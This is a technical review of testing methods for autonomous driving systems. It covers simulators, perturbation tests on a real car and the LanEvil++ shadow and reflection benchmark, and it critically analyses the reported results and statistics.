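Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the 2019 comparison and reached a different conclusion about how far the tests disagree. They raise three objections to the original:

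- It paired real and simulated drives by steering angle, even when the pictures looked quite different.
- It took the correct steering from an autopilot that followed another path, so the network was driving through views for which there was no correct answer.
- It averaged the error over the whole drive. A network that is 10 degrees off on a fifth of the frames and perfect on the rest has an average error of 2 degrees, which passes.

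In their replication, Stocco and colleagues examined only the frames just before the car failed. For each frame, they found the most similar image in the labelled training data and used its recorded steering as the correct answer. With this method, the image test missed few failures and raised few false alarms, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. In most sequences that ended in a failure, they saw steering errors accumulate.

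This fits the explanation that small errors lead the car into unfamiliar views, where the errors grow. It doesn't vindicate the ordinary recorded-image test, because such frames exist only after someone has let the network drive until it fails. Ul Haq and colleagues asked whether images from a good driver's trip predict a failure, and the evidence still indicates that they mostly do not.

Evidence from small cars is encouraging for simulators, but limited. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model with a matching simulator, and cites a study of three lane-keeping networks. The distributions of their steering angles on the real car and in the simulator were statistically indistinguishable, but the car could still make errors in different places in the two settings.

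### Rebuilding a recorded drive in three dimensions

PreScan and CARLA draw roads from hand-made models. Many newer simulators instead rebuild a real drive from its recordings, often with a method called 3D Gaussian splatting. It represents the scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs (Gaussians), each with a position, size, direction, opacity and colour. The process has these steps:

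1. Place the blobs using the recording, with separate groups for the fixed background and for each vehicle.
2. Draw the blobs as they would appear from each recorded camera position.
3. Compare the result with the real photograph, adjust the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeat about 30,000 times.
4. Move the camera to a position that the recording car never occupied, and draw the same blobs from there.

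To colour a pixel, the program sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i, αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, and the product is the share of light that the blobs in front let through. If a grey blob with value 100 and opacity 0.6 lies in front of a solid white one with value 200, the pixel's value is 0.6 · 100 + 0.4 · 200 = 140.

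*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of this kind for complete driving systems. Every quarter of a second, it renders the camera images, passes them to the system under test, moves the car along the planned path and updates the other road users. One of the four systems tested also receives simulated LiDAR.

The images develop blur and holes as the car leaves the recorded path, because the recording contains no photographs from there. A neural network repairs these defects. To decide how far to trust the repaired images, Li and colleagues measured how well UniAD and VAD, two of the systems, which both drive from six cameras, still detect vehicles and pedestrians in them. UniAD kept at least 94% of its detection score up to three metres off the path, while VAD kept more than 90% only up to about two metres. The researchers applied UniAD's limit to the other two systems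 without measuring their detection.

Yet UniAD drove much worse when it started away from the recorded path. Its driving score fell from 0.52 on the path to 0.43 at one metre away, 0.29 at two and 0.25 at three. Missed vehicles and pedestrians don't explain this, so UniAD more likely has trouble returning from unusual positions, as in the example of the car that drives off centre. The artificial images may also have impaired other parts of its perception.

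### Who caused the collision?

A rebuilt scene still needs traffic, and the simplest way to add it is to replay the other cars exactly as they drove in the recording. But if the tested car slows down more than the recording car did, the replayed car behind it doesn't brake and runs into it. AETHER can instead make each car follow its recorded route but brake when something is in the way.

Li and colleagues compared both kinds of traffic on 55 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in drives of up to 12 seconds. Each system drove each scene three times, for a total of 165 drives per system, or 161 for TransFuser after technical failures. The table gives the number of drives with a collision. The tested car counts as at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

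| System | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, reacting traffic | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Replaying traffic inflates the collision count. Almost all of the 195 collisions in which the tested car was not at fault were rear-end crashes, and only 6% of them followed hard braking by the tested car.

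According to the paper's abstract, replay also undercounts collisions that the tested car causes. All four systems caused more collisions in reacting traffic than in replay, but the difference was only four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10, so it could be due to chance.

Simulated traffic that reacts to the car can also hide a fault. If a driving system brakes for a shadow, the simulated driver behind brakes too, at up to 9 m/s², and the simulator records no collision. A real driver might be slower to brake. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their traffic behaves like real traffic.

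The choice of traffic affected the results more than image repair did. In about half of cases, replacing the traffic with three simple cars changed whether the drive ended in a collision. Switching off image repair changed the outcome in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with about 5% to 6% for repeating the same test unchanged. The simple cars also made the road emptier, so the first figure combines the effects of traffic density and behaviour. AETHER does not yet model weather, so these collision results do not measure the effect of a scene change.

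### Darker scenes with more traffic

DecoupleGS, an earlier simulator from the same group, does vary the light. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) used it to test UniAD and VAD at four levels of difficulty, with 50 drives at each level.

| Level | Light | Vehicles nearby | Behaviour of traffic | UniAD success | VAD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Clear day | 1–3 | Steady | 85% | 82% |
| Medium | Day or overcast | 4–8 | Yielding, smooth lane changes | 71% | 63% |
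| Hard | Dusk, dawn or heavy cloud | 9–15 | Close cut-ins | 52% | 41% |
| Extreme | Night or strong glare | More than 15 | Sudden braking, swerving | 31% | 22% |

Light, traffic density and aggressiveness all change together across the rows, so the success rate in the last row can't be attributed to darkness alone. A system might do just as badly in daylight among fifteen swerving cars. The road probably changes as well. DecoupleGS adjusts the light only on the vehicles it inserts, so a night scene needs a background recorded at night. Measuring the effect of darkness would take at least two more sets of drives, one with light traffic at night and one with extreme traffic by day.

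The lap tests by Ghalan and colleagues, described earlier, come closer to isolating the effect of light, because only the light or weather changed between laps of the same road. But they tested lane keeping by small networks, not collisions in traffic.

### Same road, same traffic, one change

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies this principle to full driving systems in CARLA. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds a single change that the systems did not meet in training, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal instead of a pedestrian. Each success rate is the average of three runs.

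| System | Main input | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39% | 31% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36% | 28% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52% | 46% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 71% | 57% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79% | 55% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 79% | 61% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions of objects | 85% | 58% |

PlanT 2.0 receives the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator, so poor visibility cannot affect it, yet it had the largest drop. Much of the failure on changed routes must therefore come from planning rather than perception. In one test, pedestrians walked along the road ahead of the car, and SimLingo collided in 87% of drives. It often slowed down but described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

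None of the 17 kinds of change in Fail2Drive alters the lighting. The change closest to a visibility test covers stop signs with snow, stickers or other material. Three of the four strongest systems stopped as reliably as before, but the fourth, SimLingo, went from violations in 6% of drives to 33%. SimLingo had usually recognised the sign but stopped too far from the line, which is a violation in the CARLA simulator. For these four systems, a combined score fell by about 7% when a change only required braking for something that looked unfamiliar, and by 54% when it required new behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road.

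Varying the light in this design would be easy, because CARLA can render the same route at noon and at night. A drop in the success rate would then measure the effect of the light, at least in the simulator.

### Is rendered light realistic enough?

An unrealistic simulator can cause false confidence, when a failure that would happen on the road does not happen in the simulator, or false alarms, when a failure happens only in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, which reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of these measured more than one of four things: how well simulated sensor data match real data, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Even those 61 do not necessarily show that a difference in the images changes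 a test's result.

Some evidence suggests that rendered images are good enough for ordinary light. In the DecoupleGS tests, UniAD's planned path was on average 0.76 metres from the human driver's with real images and 0.82 metres with rendered ones, compared with 0.94 to 1.15 metres in three other simulators. But two sets of plans can have the same average error and still differ on every image. AETHER uses a stricter test, comparing the plan from each rendered image with the plan from the matching real photograph. The two plans were on average 0.41 metres apart for UniAD and 0.38 metres apart for VAD. That is about half of the 0.8 metres a typical car has on each side within its lane, although some of the difference may be along the road rather than across it.

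The detection results are less favourable. On the recorded path, where rendering should be most accurate, UniAD's detection score was 30% lower with AETHER's images than with real ones (0.265 against 0.380). The three-metre trust limit does not account for this loss, because it is based only on comparisons between rendered images. Some collisions in the simulator may therefore be false alarms.

There is much less evidence for changed light. DecoupleGS corrects the colour of inserted cars quite well: adjusting the light reduces its largest colour error, measured as the angle between the rendered and real colours, from 48.5 to 6.8 degrees. But this measurement covers only the cars' pixels. The shadow under each car is just a soft, dark rounded rectangle, and according to the paper, the method may handle cast shadows and shiny reflections poorly. The images are therefore least reliable for glare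 and long shadows, which depend on these effects and matter most in a lighting test.

When the program fits the blobs to the photographs, it also stores their lighting as part of the road's colour, so a scene built from a drive recorded at noon keeps its noon shadows. Engineers currently have to choose between these realistic images, which give them little control over the light, and CARLA's, which look less like photographs but let them move the sun freely.

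Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. They argue that doing well in CARLA is a necessary first step towards safety, but not sufficient. Calling it necessary may be too strong. Chauffeur steered worse on simulated images than on real ones in a third of the paired drives, so a network can fail a simulated test because the images are simulated. Someone has to drive the same road at dusk to find out whether a failure in simulated dusk also happens in the real world.

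## A Volkswagen on a public street: disturbed camera and LiDAR input in real driving

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the sensor signals of a full-size car while it drove itself along a public street. This avoided waiting for fog, low sun or a muddy windscreen, which makes road tests slow and hard to repeat. They also drove the street in real sun, mud and rain to test whether training on altered images helps in real conditions.

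### The car and the two driving systems

The car, a Volkswagen Passat, has five cameras and three LiDAR sensors. It drove at a fixed 20 km/h on a 450-metre street with three bends, no junctions and no lane markings, where parked cars partly filled the lane.

One of the systems is an end-to-end driving network modelled on DAVE-2. It steers but does not control the speed. The researchers trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along this same street.

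The other is Autoware Mini, a modular driving system. It removes ground points from the LiDAR data, groups the rest into objects, and plans a path around them on a stored map. Satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car to within about two centimetres, so the system needs LiDAR to find obstacles but not the road.

The study covers 72 disturbances, 41 for camera images and 31 for LiDAR. Some imitate scene changes or lens blockage, such as glare, darkness, frost and raindrops. Others, such as swapped colours, do not resemble anything a driver would see. Each camera disturbance has five severity levels and each LiDAR disturbance has three.

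### From a recording to the street

The tests ran in this order:

1. The researchers applied every disturbance, at every severity, to a 128-second recording of the street in cloudy weather and measured how far each system's output moved.
2. They replayed the recording on the car's own computers to check that the program could alter the data in time. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 milliseconds for a LiDAR scan.
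3. They let the car drive while the program altered the live data. Each disturbance started at its highest severity. After a failure they tried the next level down, and they stopped at the first success.

For the camera network, the recorded-image test gives the MSE between the network's steering on the altered image and its steering on the original. This measures steering stability rather than accuracy, because it does not use the human driver's steering. The unit is clearer than in the Udacity data because the paper equates 3.14 with half a turn of the steering wheel. An MSE of 0.10 therefore means a typical change of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel, or 1.2 degrees at the tyres if the steering ratio is 15 to 1.

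Five camera disturbances, including fog and streaks of rain, were too slow to simulate live, which left 36 disturbances. Fog took 288 milliseconds per image, almost nine times the limit, so the network never drove in simulated fog.

Starting at the highest severity and testing milder levels only if the network fails reduces the number of drives, but it relies on a milder disturbance never being worse. On the recording, drawing outlines over the edges in the image changed the steering less at higher severities. The network passed the drive at the highest severity, so nobody drove it at the milder levels, where its steering had changed more on the recording.

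The paper reports 119 live drives, about as many as the settings in its results, so each setting evidently had just one. A single drive can't show how much a real car's performance varies from one drive to the next. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) tested steering networks in a Lexus on Estonian rally tracks in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*. One of their LiDAR networks needed two takeovers in about 8.5 kilometres on one day and none over the same distance the next day.

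In the Munich researchers' live tests, which they call "vehicle-in-the-loop", the Volkswagen received real sensor data with a disturbance added. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) uses the same term for tests in which a real model car received only simulated sensor data.

### What counts as a failure

Lambertenghi and colleagues sort failed drives into five types:

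- Erratic start: the steering jumps by more than 0.3 between consecutive frames right after the system starts, so the drive can't begin.
- Understeer: the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outward.
- Oversteer: the car turns too much and swerves off its path.
- Road departure: small sideways errors add up on a straight stretch until the car leaves its lane.
- Collision: the car touches a static obstacle, such as a parked car.

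The results list more than 40 collisions. The paper doesn't mention a safety driver, but someone probably stopped the car just before contact in many of these cases.

Two further measures describe how the car drove. Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car's path and a reference band, which the researchers built from three undisturbed drives. For failed drives they leave out the last five metres, so that the final swerve doesn't dominate the average. Steering jitter is the average change from one steering command to the next:

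jitter = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ |uₜ₊₁ − uₜ|

Here uₜ is the steering command at step t and n is the number of commands. A high cross-track error with low jitter means that the car drove smoothly but away from the right path, while a low error with high jitter means that it stayed close to the path but steered unsteadily.

The cross-track errors are hard to interpret because the live results include no undisturbed drive for comparison. In the later retraining test, on a longer stretch of the street, the original network averaged a cross-track error of 1.18 (presumably metres) without disturbance, which is more than in most of the disturbed drives. Parked cars also moved from day to day, which changed the path a good driver would take.

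### Glare, darkness and covered lenses

The table shows the camera disturbances most similar to a change in light or a blocked view. The highest MSE is the largest average MSE at any single severity level.

| Disturbance | Average MSE | Highest MSE | Result of live drives (5 is most severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2.27 | Passed at 2, understeered at 3 to 5 |
| Darker image | 0.56 | 1.49 | Passed at 4, understeered at 5 |
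| Brighter image | 0.07 | 0.23 | Passed at 5 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.80 | 1.88 | Passed at 5 |
| Snowflakes on the lens | 2.66 | 5.78 | Passed at 1, erratic start at 2 to 5 |
| Frost | 1.11 | 2.61 | Passed at 1, oversteered at 2, collided at 3 to 5 |
| Cut-out rectangles | 1.62 | 3.22 | Passed at 2, understeered at 3, erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Black splatter | 0.59 | 1.65 | Passed at 3, erratic start at 4 and 5 |

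In the failed glare drives, the car got roughly halfway along the route before it turned too little in a bend. At severity 2, one level below the failures, it completed the route, but its steering was already unsteady, with jitter of 8.4 compared with 3.3 in simulated raindrops.

How far this applies to real sun depends on how the software produces the glare. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes software that lays a video clip of glare over the camera image, with the severity setting how transparent the clip is, from 80% transparent to fully opaque. The overlay does not respond to the car's heading, whereas real glare shifts across the image in a bend. A low sun can also make the camera shorten its exposure, which makes the road look darker in the image.

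Severity levels are not comparable between disturbances either. For static effects such as darkening, three people set the highest level just below the point where they could no longer tell how to drive. Overlays such as glare have no such limit, so at severity 5 the overlaid clip might hide the road from a person too. The right response would then be to slow down, which this network cannot do. Its failure in the darkest image is the clearer fault, because the limit was set so that a person could still drive from that image.

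Real darkness may be harder still. The camera networks that Tampuu and colleagues trained on daytime drives steered off the road immediately at night, even with headlights on. A software error had swapped the red and blue channels of the camera image in that test, but the researchers doubt that correct colours would have made much difference.

Covering parts of the image with black rectangles did more harm than raindrops, possibly because the simulated drops are partly transparent and slide across the lens, so they rarely hide one piece of road for long. Snowflakes also drift, but they were the most harmful disturbance on the recording.

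In 12 of the 36 failed camera drives, the failure was an erratic start, so the car never set off. This is a failure of steering stability, but a parked car is in no danger. The same disturbance could be much more dangerous if it began mid-drive, for example if a lorry splashed mud on the windscreen, but the live tests don't cover that case.

### How well did the recording predict the drive?

High-pass filtering, which keeps fine detail and removes gradual changes in brightness, had an MSE of 0.10 on the recording. By the drift formula used earlier, a steering change of that size moves a car about 12 centimetres sideways in one second at 20 km/h. Yet the car collided after 96% of the route at severity 5, while it finished the route at severity 4. The error on the recording was almost the same at every severity. Each level was driven only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

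Other mild-looking disturbances caused failures more consistently. Image compression, glass-like blur and pasted-in objects had average MSEs between 0.23 and 0.35, and each made the car oversteer at severities 3, 4 and 5. Raindrops, outlined edges and a filter that evens out brightness had higher average MSEs, from 0.65 to 0.80, but caused no failure even at severity 5.

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the overall agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.56 between recorded MSE and failure rate (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64) and 0.50 between recorded MSE and jitter on the road. They also found that none of the five settings with the highest recorded errors was among the five with the highest failure rates.

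The lack of overlap means little because each setting was driven only once, so its failure rate can only be 0 or 1. All 36 failed settings therefore tie for worst, and any "worst five" among them is arbitrary. Five settings picked at random from the 36 would have no overlap with any particular five about 45% of the time.

Grouping the 36 disturbances by their highest recorded MSE gives a clearer picture:

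| Highest recorded MSE | Disturbances driven live | Failed at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Below 0.5 | 18 | 2 |

A very large change in steering on the recording always meant failure on the street, and a small one usually meant success. For changes in between, the recording predicted the result on the street no better than chance. The two failures in the last row, high-pass filtering and pixelation, matter most for safety, because a team that relied on recordings would have approved both.

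Tampuu and colleagues found a closer link on their rally tracks. Across 17 test sessions, the correlation between a network's steering error on recordings and the distance it drove between takeovers was −0.76. They compared different networks, measured error against a human driver's steering, and matched each session with a recording from the same track and season. Predicting how networks differ under these conditions may be easier than predicting how one network will react to 36 different disturbances.

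They found that the smoothness of a network's steering on recordings predicted takeovers about as well as its error did (−0.72). *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) describes a related method, which runs a network several times on each image with random neurons switched off and gives errors more weight where the outputs vary. In the CARLA simulator, ordinary measures computed on recordings predicted driving even less well than earlier studies had found, and the weighting improved the correlation by 13%.

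Simulator tests would not have reliably predicted the results on the street. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested many of the same disturbances on a DAVE-2 network in two simulators. With snow added to the image, the network completed 30% of drives in one simulator and 96% in the other. On the street, the Volkswagen's network passed with snow at the highest severity. With image compression, the simulated network completed 98% of drives in the second simulator, but the Volkswagen oversteered at three severities.

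Each of these comparisons also involves a differently trained network, so not all of the difference comes from the simulators. A fairer test used the same network on a model car and in a matching simulator. Stocco (2026) reports in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* that 58% of the failures with disturbed images occurred in both settings.

### LiDAR: small losses and many collisions

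The LiDAR system failed more often than the camera network. Sixteen of the 20 LiDAR disturbances that were fast enough for live use caused a failure, and six of those did so at all three severities. Thirty of the 36 failed drives ended in a collision.

On the recording, the main measure was retention, the share of originally detected objects that the system still detects. Strong sunlight, which adds false points to the scan, reduced retention to 66% at worst. On the street, the car finished with sunlight at the mildest of three severities and collided at the other two. Narrowing the sensor's field of view led to the same street results, although it reduced retention on the recording to as low as 23%.

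Retention was a poor guide to collisions, with a rank correlation of only 0.40 between lost detections and failure rate. Random spikes in the data left about 95% of objects detectable, yet the car failed at every severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars briefly disappear from the detections, which may keep the planner from settling on a path. Another possible cause is false objects, since noise can create clusters of points where nothing stands. Retention would miss these because it counts only lost objects.

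The simulated weather is also rough. The most detailed snow model took an average of 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers wrote faster approximations. In these, a point at distance d survives with probability

P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the severity. If half the points survive at 20 metres, a quarter survive at 40. The fast version of fog kept 77% of detections on average, compared with 88% and 95% for two physics-based versions. It caused a collision at every severity, but it may be harsher than the fog it imitates.

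The paper reports that the camera network succeeded on every undisturbed drive. It gives no undisturbed results for the LiDAR system, so some of the LiDAR failures might have happened without any disturbance.

### Retraining for real sun, mud and rain

For the last test, the researchers added one copy of each training image, with a random disturbance at a random severity, and trained the camera network further. The driver's steering was the target output for both the original and the copy, so this trains the network fairly directly to keep its steering stable.

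Tian and colleagues tested their retrained network only on additional artificial fog and rain. The Volkswagen study also used artificial disturbances for training, but it tested the networks in real conditions. Each network drove the full 450 metres three times in each condition.

| Condition | Original network: drives finished | Original network: failures | Retrained network: drives finished |
|---|---|---|---|
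| Normal | 3 of 3 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | Road departure, collision | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | Oversteer twice, collision | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | Collision three times | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | Collision, oversteer twice | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network finished all twelve drives and the original finished one. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the best evidence in the study that crude artificial disturbances can prepare a network for real ones.

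It is much weaker evidence that the retrained network is safe. With three successes out of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Even with twelve out of twelve, it could be as high as 22%, or more than one failure in every five trips down a short street.

The test also lacks a control for the extra training. The retrained network had about twice as many training images and was trained further. It drove slightly better in normal conditions too, with an average cross-track error of 1.02 instead of 1.18. A third network, with the same amount of further training on undisturbed images, would have shown how much of the gain came from the disturbances.

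Simulated raindrops caused no failure at any severity tested, but real raindrops stopped the original network in all three drives, after 35% to 61% of the route. The simulated drops were evidently too mild, or the real rain also changed something else, such as the look of the road. A team that tested only with simulated drops would have wrongly concluded that this network could handle rain on the lens.

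Real and simulated glare both caused failures, but in different places. Two of the three collisions in real sun happened 13% and 14% of the way along the route, about 60 metres from the start. The camera tests with simulated disturbances began 70 metres along the street, so they skipped that stretch.

Low jitter alone does not show that a network is safe. In mud, the original network steered more smoothly than the retrained one, with average jitter of 0.27 against 0.38, but it failed every time.

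Retraining had partly worked in simulation before. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco raised their network's success rate from 5% to 85% in the darkest simulated weather, but only from 14% to 57% in fog. The street test did not include real fog or night driving.

### One familiar street at 20 km/h

The researchers trained and tested both versions of the camera network on the same street. They recorded the training drives in autumn and tested in winter. The parked cars had moved in between, so the network could not repeat a memorised path, but the bends, kerbs and buildings were the same. The 150 training drives total at most 68 kilometres.

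Training on the test road may matter less than expected. Camera networks built by Tampuu and colleagues drove between 1.2 and 4.2 kilometres per takeover on a track they had not trained on, compared with 2.8 kilometres for a network that had. However, the networks new to the track had learned from 460 kilometres of varied rally roads. Nobody has tested the Volkswagen's retrained network on a second street.

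The low speed makes the results look better than they would on a faster road. A steering error that moves the car 12 centimetres in one second at 20 km/h moves it about 1.5 metres in the same time at 72 km/h. All the obstacles were also stationary, so avoiding a crash meant staying on the road and not hitting parked cars.

The camera network is a 2016 design that processes one image at a time. Newer systems might tolerate the same disturbances better, since several frames or cameras can supply information missing from one image. But newer designs still show a gap between results on recordings and results in driving. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three networks for openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The one with the lowest error on recordings failed in closed-loop simulation, while the other two later steered real cars for 500 users. The comparison didn't involve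 changes in light.

The simulated disturbances also share a limitation that a better network would not remove. The program adds them after the camera has recorded the image, so none of the 41 camera disturbances behaves like a real shadow on the road. A tree's shadow appears small in the distance, grows as the car approaches, and crosses the lane at an angle that depends on the sun.

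## LanEvil++: shadows and reflections mistaken for lane markings

The edges of a shadow can add false information to an image, whereas fog, blur and darkness remove information. Suppose sunlit asphalt has a pixel value of 80 and shaded asphalt 30. Sunlight that passes through a gap in a railing then leaves a strip on the road that is 50 brighter than its surroundings. The strip is long, straight and often roughly parallel to the lane, much like a painted line. It can cause a network to detect a line that isn't there with high confidence, while a network that finds no line in fog may at least output low confidence.

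*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests driving software on shadows and reflections that can be mistaken for lane markings. Its benchmark, LanEvil++, extends the one in *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### Fourteen misleading patterns

The benchmark has 14 kinds of pattern in four groups:

- Shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires.
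- Reflections of the sun, of streetlights and from other vehicles.
- Road damage, which covers cracks, repairs, tyre marks and, less obviously, guard rails.
- Pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the markings.

Zhang and colleagues say they chose these 14 patterns from US and UK crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of crashes. They also considered how often each pattern appears in driving datasets and how often openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance program, failed on it. They probably added the crash records later as a justification, because the 2024 benchmark already had the same patterns and its paper does not mention crash records. The records also mostly describe what went wrong for human drivers, who seldom mistake a fence's shadow for a lane line.

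The researchers built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator and varied one factor at a time across five levels of severity. For shadows, they changed the brightness and angle of the light but not the road.

Of the 90,292 images, 40,000 are for training and 50,292 are for testing. None of the training images contain the patterns. The test images include 14,251 of the original scenes and 36,041 of the altered ones, of which 6,441 have shadows and 17,000 have reflections. Each drive supplies 50 to 300 consecutive frames, so the shadow images come from about 20 to 130 drives.

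### Accuracy and F1

A lane detector is a network that marks the position of each lane line in an image. Accuracy is the share of points on the real lines that the detector places within 20 pixels of the right position. F1 is based on whole lines. A detected line counts as correct if more than 85% of its points are. Precision (P) is the share of detected lines that are correct, recall (R) is the share of real lines that the detector finds, and

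F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a road has four lines, and the detector finds all of them but also reports a railing's shadow as a fifth. Accuracy is still 100%, because it measures only how much of the real lines was detected. Precision falls to 4/5, so F1 is 0.89. If the detector reports the shadow instead of one of the real lines, accuracy falls to about 75% and F1 to 0.75. A false line therefore lowers accuracy only when it replaces a real one.

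The 20-pixel tolerance also allows a larger error on the road the farther ahead the point is. The benchmark's camera has a 90-degree view and produces images 1,280 pixels wide, so 20 pixels span about 0.3 metres at 10 metres ahead and 1.25 metres at 40 metres.

### From lane lines to a steering command

A lane-centring system typically steers along a path midway between the detected left and right lines. If it misplaces one line, the path shifts by half the error. Mistaking a shadow one metre inside the right-hand line for the line itself shifts the path half a metre to the left. A typical car has 0.8 metres of space on each side, so it stays in its lane. But mistaking a shadow down the middle of a 3.5-metre lane for one of the lines shifts the path by almost 0.9 metres, and the car crosses the line on the other side.

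Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, note that accuracy and F1 give a line two lanes away the same weight as the lines of the car's own lane. To test whether these scores predict how well a car drives, they connected four lane detectors to openpilot's steering controller and a model of a car's motion. They measured how far the simulated car moved from the lane centre in 100 one-second clips of real roads. They then repeated the test with a 36-metre pattern on the road that they had computed to mislead each detector.

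| Detector | Accuracy, normal road | Deviation, normal road | Accuracy, misleading pattern | Deviation, misleading pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |

On normal roads, a 15-point gap in accuracy made almost no difference to the driving. With the pattern, PolyLaneNet stayed closest to the centre, although two detectors had higher accuracy. The loss of accuracy was a better guide to how far each detector's car would deviate. PolyLaneNet lost 19 points, SCNN 25, UltraFast 32 and LaneATT 38, and their deviations increased in the same order. Four detectors are too few to establish a rule, but the result gives some support to measuring drops in accuracy, as LanEvil++ does.

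On normal roads, both of the usual scores correlate negatively with deviation, at −0.55 or stronger. This means the car deviated less in clips where the detector scored higher, as it should if the scores are useful. Sato and Chen instead take the correlation as evidence that the scores conflict with driving quality. Their stronger evidence is that the correlation almost disappeared when the misleading pattern was present.

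### Which pattern does the most harm?

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors on the clean images and tested them on the rest. On average, the patterns reduced accuracy by 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49. The table gives the drops in percentage points for shadows and reflections.

| Detector | How it finds a line | Accuracy, shadows | Accuracy, reflections | F1, shadows | F1, reflections |
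|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Labels every pixel | 5.0 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| UFLD | Picks one position per image row | 6.3 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| CLRNet | Adjusts preset lines | 6.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| LaneATT | Adjusts preset lines | 6.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| LaneFormer | Adjusts preset lines | 7.2 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 15.2 |
| BezierLaneNet | Fits a smooth curve | 9.5 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
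| GANet | Finds key points and groups them | 9.6 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| Average | | 7.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 13.4 |

LanEvil++ calls shadows the most disruptive pattern because they lowered accuracy by an average of 7.20 points. However, five of the seven detectors lost more accuracy to reflections. The average drop is larger for shadows mainly because of BezierLaneNet, and reflections lowered F1 more. Both lowered accuracy much more than hidden markings (3.0 points) or road damage (2.6 points).

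A detector that loses a lot of accuracy in shadow can still be more accurate than one that loses little. GANet lost the most but still reached 83%, while SCNN, which lost the least, reached only 70% on the same scenes without the shadows.

Severity mattered more than the type of pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19.1 at the most severe, where F1 fell by 33.9. If all five levels counted equally, the overall drop in accuracy would be at least 5.8 points. The actual drop is 5.27, so the most severe images must have less than a fifth of the weight, and the overall average mostly describes mild cases.

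### Driving models that answer in words

Zhang and colleagues also tested four models that combine vision with language: DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive. The models took six-frame clips as input and answered questions about the scene, the traffic, the lanes and what the car should do. The benchmark has 1,596 clips and 41,855 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, wrote the pairs, and people corrected them.

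The GPT score is ChatGPT's rating of how well an answer's meaning matches a reference answer, and the language score compares the wording. The patterns lowered the GPT score by 2.03 points on average and the language score by 0.75. Shadows lowered them least, by 0.56 and 0.33 points.

These drops in GPT score can't be compared with the lane detectors' larger drops in accuracy, because the two scores measure different things. A detector loses accuracy when it places points too far from a line. A language model can say correctly that there is a solid white line on the right without locating it to the nearest metre, and most of the questions aren't about lane lines at all.

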